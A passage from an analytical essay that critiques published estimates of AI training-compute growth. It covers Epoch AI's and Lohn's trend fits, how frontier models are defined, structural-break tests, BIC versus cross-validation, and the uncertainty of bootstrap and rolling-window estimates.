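The bootstrap also treats the two groups as fixed. Sevilla and colleagues first decided from the chart which models stood apart, then chose thresholds that would reproduce their selection. Another reader might have drawn the boundary elsewhere, and the intervals don't account for that.

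A deeper difficulty is that compute defines the groups and is also what the fitted lines are meant to explain. In a single bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of values lie at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. One of the study's fits has 83 models from 2016 to 2022, so a single population with that distribution would produce about 19 "large-scale" models, compared with the study's 20.

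The gap between the groups is no better as evidence. With a scatter of 1.3 OOM, cutting a bell-shaped distribution at that point puts the averages of the two parts 1.7 standard deviations apart, which is about 2.2 OOM, or a factor of 170. In the study's fits, large-scale models use about 1,000 times as much compute as regular-scale ones at the start of 2016 and 60 times as much in early 2022. A single population with the same scatter would give a gap within that range.

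If there were two populations, few models should lie near the boundary. But lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 moves 12 models into the large-scale group, whereas a single bell-shaped population would have about six in that band. The researchers named 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, including Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI Five, DALL-E and Switch, a large Google language model.

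Selecting on compute can also change the slopes. An invented example has 24 models, four in each of six years, all on one trend that grows by exactly 0.6 OOM per year. Every year, two models lie above the trend, by 1 and 0.5 OOM, and two lie below it by the same amounts. We can then apply the rule of 0.76 to these models with a window of 1.5 years.

In the middle years, a model has neighbours from the year before, the same year and the year after. The top model scores 1.13 and the second model 0.54, so only the top model is large-scale. In the last year there are no later neighbours, so the neighbours' average is lower and the second model's score rises to 1.00. Both models above the trend then enter the large-scale group.

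| Group | Models | Slope | Doubling time | Scatter around the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 0.83 OOM |
| "Large-scale" | 7 | 0.55 | 6.5 months | 0.18 OOM |
| "Regular-scale" | 17 | 0.55 | 6.5 months | 0.64 OOM |

Both groups now grow more slowly than the population they came from. The model from the last year that moved to the upper group is the lowest there and would have been the highest in the lower group, so moving it lowers the end of both trend lines. The upper group also has much less scatter, as expected in a sample selected by compute.

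The effect in this example is half a month, while the study's two groups differ by more than four months, so the missing later neighbours could explain part of that difference but probably not most of it. The group's changing make-up may matter more, since game-playing systems are prominent among the early large-scale models and language models among the later ones. A commenter suggested that the early systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were flattening the trend. Sevilla replied that removing them left the median slope unchanged and mainly reduced the noise.

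### The case for two trends

Sevilla and colleagues answered the charge of arbitrariness by moving the threshold.

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Doubling time, large-scale | 95% interval | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 | 6.7 months |

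The large-scale estimate changes little even when the number of models in the group increases by more than half. This suggests that the exact threshold matters little, but it doesn't test whether the models should be split at all, because a single population would also give similar slopes at nearby thresholds. At the lowest threshold, estimated growth is slower in both groups, as in the invented example. Most of the 13 borderline models date from 2019 or later, so moving them lowers the late end of both lines.

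Even if one accepts the two groups, the slower growth of large-scale models is only borderline significant. At the 0.76 threshold, the slope is 0.60 OOM per year for regular-scale models and 0.35 for large-scale models. The difference is 0.25, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.49 if the two estimates are independent. At the 0.54 threshold, the interval for the difference just reaches zero.

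The two-trend reading also attributed OpenAI's faster growth to drawing one line through both groups. Splitting the models removes about half of the difference in slope. In OpenAI's window, the doubling time rises from 3.7 months for all models to 4.5 for regular-scale models, compared with 5.7 for either sample over the whole period from 2012 to 2022. The interval for the 4.5 months runs from 3.2 to 7.8, so the remaining half could be chance.

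The researchers also argued that the large-scale trend fitted developments after 2017 better than OpenAI's single trend did. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because they had fitted the large-scale trend partly to those developments.

Their most substantive argument was that from 2016 companies became willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have suggested. Such a change would be a reason, independent of the shape of the data, to split the models into two groups. They cited rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These figures support the idea that AlphaGo Zero was an unusual project, but they are weaker evidence for a common large-scale trend, since the cost falls by a factor of almost eight from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3. The estimates also depend heavily on the compute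 figures, so they are not independent evidence. Records of what the companies had budgeted, and why, would be better. The researchers conceded that without inside knowledge they could not tell a new category of project from the continuation of a trend.

The same problem affects a later study that used the split. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) combined compute estimates with chip prices for 124 systems. Costs grew by 0.49 OOM per year for all systems but by only 0.2 for large-scale ones. This contrast resembles the one in compute growth because both come largely from the same compute figures and grouping.

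The two trends could not both continue for long. The gap between them was 60x in early 2022 and closes by 0.25 OOM per year, so the lines would meet around 2029. Large-scale models would then use no more compute than regular-scale ones, which contradicts their definition. The 10-month doubling time can describe 2016 to 2022, but it is a poor basis for long extrapolations.

In their summary of the study, Sevilla and colleagues called the three eras one of its "more speculative" contributions. They wrote that the large-scale trend might be noise and that more data would be needed to be certain. The doubling time of 5.6 months for all models does not depend on whether large-scale models follow a separate trend, because it uses both groups together.

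By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the 2022 study. Applied to models from 2010 to May 2024, the old 0.76 rule gives growth of 3.7x per year for large-scale models (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x). Over the same period, the top-10 rule that Epoch AI adopted instead gives 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). The two intervals do not overlap, so the definition of a very large model changed the result by more than the sampling error in either estimate. The 3.7x figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.3x, which covered only 2016 to 2022.

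## Fitting a slowdown: CSET in 2023 and Epoch AI in 2024

The 2022 study fitted a separate trend to the largest models. Two later analyses used only the largest models and allowed their growth rate to change over time. Both found that growth had slowed around 2017 or 2018. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published the first in December 2023. Epoch AI published the second in May 2024. Epoch's estimates of recent growth range from 3.3x to 5.3x per year, depending on the shape of the fitted trend and whether two AlphaGo systems are included.

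### Bent lines and broken lines

Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, writes a kinked line in a form that carries over directly to compute, where it becomes a kinked exponential:

log10(C) = a + b1·min(t − τ, 0) + b2·max(t − τ, 0) + error

The breakpoint is τ, and a is the height of the line at that date. The slope is b1 before τ, where the last term is zero, and b2 after τ, where the middle term is zero. Epoch AI labels this model "discrete acceleration" in its tables, even when growth slows.

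A discontinuous fit adds a jump of d orders of magnitude at the breakpoint:

log10(C) = a + b1·(t − τ) + error, before τ

log10(C) = a + d + b2·(t − τ) + error, from τ onwards

The jump can be negative, in which case the later line starts below the end of the earlier one.

If the analyst knew τ, least squares would give the other parameters as easily as it does for a straight line. Since τ is unknown, analysts usually try a series of dates, fit the line for each, and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared distances. In an invented example, ten models are released one a year from year 0 to year 9, with log10(C) values of 19.1, 19.8, 21.2, 21.9, 23.1, 23.4, 24.2, 24.3, 24.9 and 25.6. These values come from a trend that grows 10x per year until year 4 and about 3.2x per year afterwards, plus errors of up to 0.2 OOM.

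| Breakpoint tried | Sum of squared distances | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.65 | 17.6x | 4.1x |
| Year 3 | 0.42 | 12.3x | 3.6x |
| Year 4 | 0.22 | 10.0x | 3.1x |
| Year 5 | 0.42 | 8.1x | 2.8x |
| Year 6 | 0.63 | 6.9x | 2.3x |

The search finds the right year. Placing the break a year too early changes the growth rate in the last column to 3.6x, and placing it a year too late changes it to 2.8x. A single straight line through the same ten models gives 5.1x, which is not the growth rate of either period.

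Analysts also have to decide how close to the ends of the data a break may fall. A break that leaves only three models on one side can fit those three almost perfectly without reflecting a real change in growth. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI excluded any date that left fewer than ten models in a segment. The choice of minimum can change the result. In a comparison of Chinese and other language models using data from January 2025, Epoch AI found steady growth of 4.8x per year outside China with a minimum of ten models per segment. With a minimum of five, the same procedure selected a break in late 2019, followed by growth of 4.4x per year.

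### Charging for extra parameters

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets the better fit of a bent line against the cost of its extra parameters. For normally distributed errors it is

BIC = n·ln(S / n) + k·ln(n) + constant

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared distances from the line, and k is the number of parameters. The constant is the same for every line fitted to the same data, so only differences in BIC matter, and a lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters, a line with a kink has four, including the date of the kink, and a discontinuous fit has five.

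| Line through the ten invented models | k | S | n·ln(S / n) | k·ln(n) | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 1.53 | −18.7 | 4.6 | −14.1 |
| Kinked at year 4 | 4 | 0.22 | −38.2 | 9.2 | −29.0 |
| With a jump after year 4 | 5 | 0.21 | −38.4 | 11.5 | −26.9 |

The line with a kink scores 14.9 points better than the straight line. Adding a jump reduces S slightly further, but the gain is only 0.2 points, less than the 2.3-point penalty for a fifth parameter with ten models.

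The Akaike information criterion (AIC) uses the same formula with 2 in place of ln(n), so its penalty for each parameter is smaller when the data include eight or more models. Analysts often convert a difference of Δ in AIC into odds of e^(Δ/2) to 1. In the invented data, the AIC for the kink is better by 15.5 points, which gives odds of about 2,300 to 1 in its favor.

### Lohn's near-record models

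In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) analyzed only the models in Epoch AI's November 2023 database that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line with a slowdown fitted these models far better than a straight line. The BIC difference was 32, and Lohn calls a difference below 2 insignificant, 2 to 5 weak evidence and 5 to 10 strong evidence. The chance that the straight line was the better description was one in fifty million by the Akaike criterion.

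That last figure compares two shapes, assuming that the models are independent and scatter normally around the line, so it is not the probability that growth never slowed. It also depends on the criterion, since a BIC difference of 32, converted the same way, gives odds of about one in nine million. Together, the two figures imply a sample of roughly 40 models, if the kink's second slope and date count as two extra parameters.

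The selection rule also affects the result. Epoch AI describes the rule as covering models "within 10%" of the record holder's compute, meaning models with at least a tenth of that compute. Each new record therefore raises the entry requirement for every later model. Once AlphaGo Zero holds the record, a model needs about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to enter. This excludes smaller models from 2018 and 2019, so the later part of the line starts higher and has a lower slope. For this reason, Epoch AI considers the rule more sensitive to outliers than its own top-10 rule, under which AlphaGo Zero takes up only one place.

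The record-setting models in the 2022 study had shown no such slowdown, but Sevilla and colleagues fitted the periods before and after the jump in compute separately. A kinked line is continuous, so it represents a sudden rise as faster growth in the years around it. This can make the earlier slope steeper and the estimated slowdown larger.

Lohn also cited the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models as a sign of slowing, since they lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. The gaps alone are weak evidence about compute growth, because the increase in compute from one model to the next also varied. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is growth of about 4.5x per year over the 33 months between them.

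### Epoch AI's top ten

Epoch AI asked the same question about its top-10 frontier models from 2010 to May 2024. It fitted a straight line, a kinked line and a discontinuous line, each with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. For the fits with a break, the table gives the growth rate after the break.

| Data and shape | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time | Breakpoint (90% interval) | BIC difference from straight line |
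|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo, straight | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months | none | 0 |
| With AlphaGo, kink | 3.3x (2.8 to 4.1) | 6.9 months | Jan 2018 (Dec 2016 to Jan 2018) | −37.9 |
| With AlphaGo, jump allowed | 4.4x (3.7 to 5.3) | 5.7 months | June 2018 (Dec 2016 to Apr 2019) | −44.2 |
| Without AlphaGo, straight | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 5.0 months | none | 0 |
| Without AlphaGo, kink | 4.2x (3.6 to 4.9) | 5.8 months | Jan 2018 (Oct 2016 to Aug 2019) | −20.9 |
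| Without AlphaGo, jump allowed | 4.8x (3.8 to 6.0) | 5.3 months | Aug 2018 (Sept 2014 to June 2020) | −19.2 |

Every fit with a break is much better than the straight-line fit. (For notable models as a whole, the same procedure found no robust preference for a break.) The article summarizes frontier growth since 2018 as 4.2x per year, but qualifies that reading with the words "not confident".

The result agrees with Lohn's but does not independently confirm it, because both analyses used the same database and many of the same models. Epoch AI later fitted a straight line only to frontier models since 2018 and obtained 4.17x per year, the same rate as the later part of the kinked line fitted without the AlphaGo systems. That agreement is unsurprising, because that part of the kinked line rests on much the same data.

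### Two models and the slope that follows them

Removing the two AlphaGo systems barely changes the straight-line fit, which gives 5.26x with them and 5.30x without. Both appeared in 2017, close to the window's midpoint in March of that year, and a model near the midpoint has almost no leverage on the slope.

Adding a break in January 2018 changes this. The AlphaGo systems sit just before the point where the two lines must meet, and they pull that point up. The later line has to start from the raised point and still pass through the models of 2023 and 2024, so it is flatter. Removing these two models raises growth after the break from 3.3x to 4.2x per year. They also determine the estimated date of the break. With them in the data, the interval for that date ends at the central estimate, January 2018, three months after AlphaGo Zero came out.

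When the fit allows a jump, the later line no longer has to meet the earlier one. Removing the two AlphaGo systems still raises growth from 4.4x to 4.8x, even though neither falls after the break. Part of the reason must be the top-10 rule. The two systems held places in the ranking for years, and without them, smaller models from 2018 onwards can take those places. The later line then starts lower and rises more steeply. The breakpoint also moves by two months.

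The article's main text reports that the kink model fits best when the AlphaGo systems are included, with growth of 3.3x, the lowest of the published rates. In the appendix, however, the discontinuous model does better on both of Epoch AI's criteria, with a BIC 6.3 points lower and a lower cross-validation error. A footnote names it as the preferred model.

The winning model also has a problem. Its later slope is steeper than the kinked model's, which implies that the later line starts below the end of the earlier one, as if frontier compute had suddenly dropped in mid-2018. In fact, nobody repeated a run like AlphaGo Zero's for a while. In its analysis of Chinese models, Epoch AI rejected fits with downward jumps as an implausible description of scaling at the frontier.

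Epoch AI justified excluding the two systems by saying they are atypical of modern machine learning, since most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data. This is a better reason than distance from the trend line alone, because it does not depend on the result. But the article removed only the two systems that distorted the trend, even though much of the description also fits AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft system.

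Without the AlphaGo systems, the BIC values for the kink and the jump differ by 1.7 points, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale. The interval for the growth rate after the break is 3.6x to 4.9x with a kink and 3.8x to 6.0x when a jump is allowed. Only the second interval includes 5.3x, the rate for the whole period. The case for slower growth since 2018, rather than a one-off shift in level, therefore depends on choosing the kink.

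### Why cross-validation hardly notices the kink

Epoch AI also compared the fits by ten-fold cross-validation. This method divides the models into ten parts, fits the line to nine, measures the squared error on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been left out once.

| Shape | Mean squared error with AlphaGo | Mean squared error without AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Kink | 0.63 | 0.51 |
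| Jump allowed | 0.60 | 0.54 |

With the AlphaGo systems in the data, a break clearly improves predictions. Without them, the kink reduces the error by only 4%, and a model with a jump predicts slightly worse than the straight line. Yet the kink still has the better BIC by 20.9 points, far above the threshold for "strong" on Lohn's scale.

BIC adds up the improvement in fit over the whole sample, so a modest gain per model can add up to strong evidence that the slope changed. Cross-validation measures how much closer the line comes, on average, to models left out of the fit. A typical frontier model lies about 0.7 OOM (a factor of five) from the line, and most of that distance remains whichever line the analyst uses.

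Estimating a second slope and a date also makes each slope less certain, because it rests on only part of the data. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, show that because of this trade-off, forecasts are more accurate when they ignore small breaks. A model without a slowdown can therefore forecast compute growth better even if a small slowdown did occur.

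This explains the direction of the disagreement but perhaps not all of its size. Epoch AI does not give the number of frontier models, but its BIC and error figures imply about 95. (The same calculation gives about the right number for its notable models, of which there are 333.) With 95 models, BIC penalizes two extra parameters by 9.1 points. For the kinked fit to still come out 20.9 points ahead, it must reduce the squared error on the data used for fitting by about 27%. On held-out data, the two extra parameters should shrink that improvement by only about 4 percentage points, but the measured improvement was only 4%.

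Some of the gap may be noise, since the cross-validation errors have wide intervals (0.38 to 0.67 for the straight line and 0.36 to 0.63 for the kink). Some may arise because the breakpoint moves when a tenth of the models is left out. The frontier models may also not be independent, which would make the BIC difference look more decisive than it is.

Cross-validation also does not settle which rate to extrapolate, because it mostly tests predictions for models with others before and after them in time, where the straight and kinked lines are close together. The lines separate beyond the end of the data: five years of growth at 5.3x per year gives about 3.3 times as much compute as five years at 4.2x.

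### Which definition of the frontier matters

A top 10 is an arbitrary choice, so Epoch AI repeated the straight-line fit for every N from 5 to 20.

| Rule for frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 5.32x | 5.0 months |
| Top 11 (lowest) | 5.15x | 5.1 months |
| Top 17 (highest) | 5.44x | 4.9 months |
| Top 20 | 5.43x | 4.9 months |
| Z-score of at least 0.76 | 3.7x | 6.4 months |

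All of the top-N estimates lie inside the 90% interval for N = 10, and for every N, a discontinuous fit beat the straight line in all of the bootstrap samples. This suggests that the choice of N matters little. But the sixteen results are not independent, because every model in the top 5 is also in the top 20, so the top-N samples share their most influential members.

One reason for the much lower rate under the older Z-score rule may be that it keeps about a fifth of models, however many come out, while a top 10 becomes more selective as the field grows. The 2022 dataset had only five models dated between 2010 and AlexNet's release in September 2012, so a top 10 could include all of them. By the 2020s, it included only a small minority of models.

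A rough calculation shows that this could matter. Suppose the top ten at first cover the upper half of recent models and twelve years later only the top tenth. In a normal distribution, the threshold for entering the top ten then rises from the average to 1.28 standard deviations above it. With a scatter of 1.3 OOM, that adds 1.7 OOM over the twelve years, or 0.14 OOM per year, even if the distribution itself does not move. For comparison, the difference between 3.7x and 5.3x is 0.16 OOM per year. The top-10 rate is still a fair description of the largest runs, since more competitors produce larger extremes, but it is a worse guide to how fast a given developer scales up.

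Epoch AI's tables also give a reason not to read much into small BIC differences. For N = 10 with the AlphaGo systems, one table lists the discontinuous fit's advantage over the straight line as 44.2 points, and another lists it as 39.6. The 6.3 points that separate the jump from the kink are only slightly more than this 4.6-point discrepancy.

### What the bootstrap intervals leave out

The interval for the straight line, 4.9x to 5.7x, contains none of the four estimates of growth after a break. The highest of them, 4.82x, is just below the interval's lower end of 4.86x. The interval may be sound for average growth between 2010 and 2024, but it is misleading as a measure of uncertainty about current growth, because every bootstrap draw fits a straight line to the whole period and so cannot show a bend. Changing the shape of the trend and the outlier rule in Epoch AI's article produces estimates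 of recent growth from 3.3x to 5.3x, a range more than twice as wide as the interval.

The bootstrap also treats the models as independent draws, but whether a model enters a running top 10 depends on the compute of those already there, and several entries may come from one developer using one cluster. Resampling from a finished list of frontier models keeps the entry decisions fixed. Resampling the whole database and rebuilding the top 10 each time would be closer to the real process, although a very large model drawn twice would then take two places.

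If, hypothetically, the 95 or so models came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors within each group, they would carry about as much information as 38 independent models. The interval from the straight-line fit would widen from 4.9x–5.7x to about 4.7x–6.0x. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink's BIC advantage would shrink from 20.9 points to about 5, which is the border between weak and strong evidence on Lohn's scale.

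A trend with a break outperformed a straight line in 100% of the bootstrap samples, but dependence between the samples also limits what this result shows. Each sample is drawn from the original list of AI models and leaves out about a third of them. If the trend in the original list bends by chance, it will bend the same way in most of the samples.

Significance tests have a separate problem, because the analyst chose the break date by looking at the data. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) explains that for a date fixed in advance, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution when there is no break. When the analyst tries many dates and keeps the most favourable one, the statistic is the largest of many, so the ordinary critical values are too low. The theory behind those values also fails, because a line without a break has no break date to estimate.

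Hansen (2015), for example, fitted a kink to the relation between government debt and economic growth in 218 years of American data. The best-fitting kink was at a debt of 44% of GDP, with a test statistic of 5.66. The p-value would have been about 0.02 if the kink's location had been known beforehand, but it was 0.15 in a simulation that repeated the search for the location in every artificial sample. The data therefore could not establish that a kink existed.

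Epoch AI reports ordinary chi-squared tests, with a p-value of 1.5 × 10^−7 for the kink when the AlphaGo systems are excluded. Correcting only for the search over break dates would not overturn this result, because multiplying the p-value by 150, roughly the number of months in which the break could have fallen, gives only 0.00002. Dependence among the models is a bigger problem because it weakens the evidence even before that correction.

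Searching for the date also affects the interval for the later growth rate. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, studied a series whose average shifts once at an unknown date. In the worst case, a test that treated the estimated date as the true one rejected a correct value almost 30% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%. The remedy is to repeat the search in every bootstrap draw. In *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems' skill at designing experiments, Jaffe, Sherburn and colleagues found that doing so widened the interval for a doubling time from 2.3–4.8 months to 1.7–5.0 months.

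Epoch AI's tables give an interval for the breakpoint, so its bootstrap evidently let the date vary. This helps, but the intervals may still understate the uncertainty. In simulations by Hansen, 90% bootstrap intervals for the later slope contained the true value only 81% to 88% of the time, depending on the method and the size of the kink, even though the breakpoint was re-estimated in each bootstrap sample.

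The date of the slowdown is the least certain part of the result. Without the AlphaGo systems, its interval covers almost three years for the kink and almost six when a jump is allowed. The difference may be due to a result in *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019). If the true trend has a kink but the analyst allows a jump, the error in the date shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many models instead of four.

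Growth may have slowed gradually rather than at a particular date. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that a test for a break will, given enough data, reject a straight line and report a break date even when the trend only curves. The proof concerns accelerating warming, but a gradual slowdown poses the same problem. The only smooth curve Epoch AI tried was a hyperbola, which describes ever faster growth, and it fitted the frontier models much worse than the straight line did. A curve that gradually flattens remains untested. It would suit Epoch AI's tentative explanation that developers first scaled up on small, cheap clusters and then needed large dedicated ones beyond about 10^22 FLOP, since different developers would have reached that point at different times.

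Finally, the confidence level of the published intervals is unclear. The main text gives October 2016 to August 2019 as an 80% interval for the breakpoint, and the introduction to the appendix also describes its intervals as 80%. But the column headings in the appendix label the same intervals as 90%. If 80% is correct, the 90% interval for growth after the breakpoint would be about 3.4x to 5.1x per year instead of 3.6x to 4.9x.

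## Long and short time windows: the estimates for all notable models

Among the published growth rates, the one for notable models since 2010 has changed least. It was 4.4x per year in the 2022 study, 4.1x in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and 4.4x in the headline of a later Epoch AI page with data to September 2025. The estimate has been stable partly because estimates over long windows respond slowly to changes in growth. It is also partly luck, because enlarging the database lowered the estimate and newer models then raised it by about as much.

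### Fixed, expanding and rolling windows

A *fixed* window keeps the same start and end dates each time an analyst repeats the estimate, so if the growth rate for 2010 to 2022 changes, the data or the method must have changed. An *expanding* window keeps its start date while its end date moves forward, as in figures for growth "since 2010". A *rolling* window keeps its length while both dates move forward, so old models drop out as new ones enter.

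An expanding window hides recent changes. Suppose models arrive evenly and growth switches to a new rate when a share f of the window remains. The slope of a straight line through the whole window then moves by only part of the difference between the two rates:

share of the change that shows = f²·(3 − 2f)

If growth rose from 4x to 8x per year two years before the end of a 14-year window, f would be 1/7 and the share about 6%, so the estimate would rise from 4.0x to 4.2x. Successive estimates also use mostly the same models, so their agreement is weak evidence that growth has held steady.

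### Why short windows are weak

A rolling window would reveal the change sooner, but with much more noise. Suppose r models arrive evenly each year for L years. The number of models is then rL, and the standard deviation of their dates is L/√12. Putting both into the formula for the standard error of a slope gives

SE(b) = s / (√(rL) · L/√12) = √12·s / (√r · L^1.5)

The standard error is proportional to L^-1.5, where L is the length of the window, so halving the window multiplies the error by 2^1.5, or 2.8. A shorter window has fewer models, which accounts for a factor of L^0.5, and those models are closer together in time, which accounts for the remaining factor of L. The table shows the effect for 23 models a year, a scatter of 1.8 OOM and true growth of 4.1x.

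| Window | Models | Standard error (OOM per year) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 years | 333 | 0.024 | 3.7x to 4.5x |
| 7.2 years | 167 | 0.067 | 3.2x to 5.3x |
| 3.6 years | 83 | 0.19 | 2.0x to 8.4x |
| 1.8 years | 42 | 0.54 | 0.5x to 31x |

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.1x per year from January 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. For the part of that period after February 2022, its estimate was 4.4x, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Epoch AI concluded that the trend had held, but the second interval is also compatible with the annual growth factor having halved or doubled. Over five years, compute would grow about 8-fold at the lower end of that interval and 230,000-fold at the upper end.

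Epoch AI obtained the first interval by bootstrap, but the formula reproduces it, in a check that is not Epoch AI's own. The scatter is about 1.8 OOM, the square root of the cross-validation error of 3.27 in Epoch AI's tables. The standard deviation of the dates has to be assumed, and 3.3 years is reasonable because the models in the later list up to May 2024 have that spread. With 333 models, the standard error is 1.8 / (√333 × 3.3), or 0.030, and the interval is 3.7x to 4.6x.

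The later list has about 140 models in the short window. If their dates are spread evenly, the formula gives an interval of 1.8x to 10.5x, a little narrower than the published one. On a log scale, the published interval for the short window is about 9 times as wide as the one for the long window. Under the 1.5-power rule, it would be 16 times as wide, but the database has many more models per year after 2020 than before, which partly makes up for the short period.

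Even at the recent rate of about 60 models a year, a window would need to span almost six years for a 90% interval around 5x to exclude 4x. A change of that size for notable models as a group could therefore go unconfirmed for years.

### New years and a larger database

The successive estimates differ in both their end dates and their data. The 2022 study used 98 models, and Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333, many of them older models added to the database in the meantime. Separating the two effects requires calculating growth rates for different end dates from a single version of the database.

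In the 2024 analysis, growth was 3.2x for 2010 to June 2020 and 4.1x for 2010 to May 2024, using the same database. The later Epoch AI page lists about 440 models with their dates and compute, which is enough for a rough refit with other end dates. The last column below comes from averaging log compute by calendar year and fitting a line to the averages, weighting each year by its number of models. This refit is not an Epoch AI result.

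| Window from 2010 to | 2022 study | Epoch AI's 2024 database | Later list, yearly averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | – | 3.2x (2.7x to 3.8x) | 3.0x |
| February 2022 | 4.4x (95%: 3.8x to 5.3x) | – | 3.7x |
| May 2024 | – | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 3.9x |
| September 2025 | – | – | 4.4x |

The refit of the whole list matches the 4.4x in the page's headline, but the page's results table gives 4.7x, from 428 models. The headline and the table may come from different versions of the data.

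In the later list, the growth rate rises each time the window is extended. Using a larger database, however, lowered the rate. For the window ending in February 2022, growth is 3.7x in the later list and 4.4x in the 2022 study.

The added models lowered the recent end of the trend line much more than the early end. The line in the 2022 study ran from about 10^15 FLOP in 2010 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP in early 2022. The line for the later list starts at about half that 2010 value and ends at about one-sixteenth of that 2022 value.

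Sevilla and colleagues had reasoned that a larger dataset would contain more little-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that use less compute. If those papers were spread evenly over time, the trend line would move down without changing its slope. For recent eras they expected a shorter doubling time, because smaller models seemed to be growing faster than the largest ones. For 2010 to 2022 as a whole, the doubling time instead lengthened from 5.6 to about 6.4 months.

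The larger database even reversed the apparent change in growth within that period.

| Period | 2022 study | Later list, yearly averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | 4.8x (20 models) | 3.3x (53 models) |
| 2016 to 2022 | 3.5x (79 models) | 5.9x (about 190 models) |

An analyst in 2022 might have seen a slowdown, whereas one using the later list would see an acceleration. Both early estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the 20 models in the 2022 study runs from 2.7x to 8.4x, so the slowdown was never well supported.

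The rules for including models have changed too. The *Epoch Database Guide*, Epoch AI's manual from early 2024, does not list training cost among the criteria for a notable model. By September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also counted models as notable if they cost more than a million dollars to develop. The threshold is now a million dollars of training compute or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. The *Changelog* has no entry for the new rule, so it is hard to tell exactly which estimates the rule affects.

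A cost rule selects models partly by their training compute, which is the quantity the trend is meant to measure. Few early models would have cost a million dollars to train, so the rule can add expensive recent models without adding comparable ones from the early 2010s, which makes the trend line steeper.

Corrections to individual models' compute figures matter much less here. The later list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than the figure used in the analyses of OpenAI's trend. Using the lower figure raises the slope for all notable models by only about 0.001 OOM per year, because AlphaGo Zero is one of hundreds of models and its date is near their average.

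### A rough rolling fit

Nobody appears to have published a rolling fit for notable models. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the highest compute so far in Epoch AI's database but does not estimate a slope. The closest published reanalysis is *Historical Baseline* (May 2026), which an automated pipeline produced from Epoch AI's public file. It uses fixed windows and does not test for a structural break, leaving that as an open question.

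For 370 notable models since 2018, *Historical Baseline* finds growth of 6.3x per year, with an R² of 0.50. These figures imply a 90% interval of about 5.4x to 7.4x, which lies above Epoch AI's interval of 4.3x to 5.2x for growth since 2010. A straight line through all 521 models since 1950 gives only 2.1x per year, with a higher R² of 0.76. The higher R² does not make the line a better description of growth, which was much slower before 2010. R² tends to be higher in a long window because compute rises so much, even when the trend bends.

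The table shows a rough rolling fit to the yearly averages from Epoch AI's list, using five-year windows. The intervals are based on an assumed scatter of 1.8 OOM.

| Window | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | 42 | 3.0x | 1.4x to 6.2x |
| 2012 to 2016 | 58 | 3.0x | 1.6x to 5.6x |
| 2014 to 2018 | 84 | 1.5x | 0.9x to 2.5x |
| 2016 to 2020 | 129 | 4.7x | 3.0x to 7.4x |
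| 2018 to 2022 | 215 | 7.2x | 5.1x to 10.1x |
| 2020 to 2024 | 271 | 6.2x | 4.5x to 8.4x |

Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 1.5x and 7.2x. Growth may have stalled and then surged, but the mix of models also changed. The list for 2018 includes eight small language models of older designs, LSTMs and QRNNs, which process text one step at a time. Only five more appear in the next four years. All thirteen used less than 10^18 FLOP, while BERT-Large, a Google language model from 2018, used 2.8 × 10^20.

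Removing the thirteen models, 6% of the sample, lowers estimated growth for 2018 to 2022 from 7.2x to about 5.0x, just below the original interval. Most of them date from the start of the window, where their low compute makes the fitted line steeper. They also lower the end of the line for 2014 to 2018, so the same models contribute to both the apparent stall and the surge after it.

No treatment of such models is obviously correct. They were real attempts to advance the state of the art, and a trend for notable models should include them if they meet the criteria. But if a database covers one kind of small model thoroughly in some years and not in others, the rolling slope partly reflects how the database was compiled.

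### Tests for acceleration

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tested whether growth among notable models had changed. It compared the straight line against three alternatives (a kink, a jump and a hyperbola), using BIC and cross-validation as it had for frontier models.

| Shape | BIC difference from straight line | Cross-validation error | Bootstrap samples that preferred it to the line | Later growth (90% interval) |
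|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 | 3.27 | – | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) |
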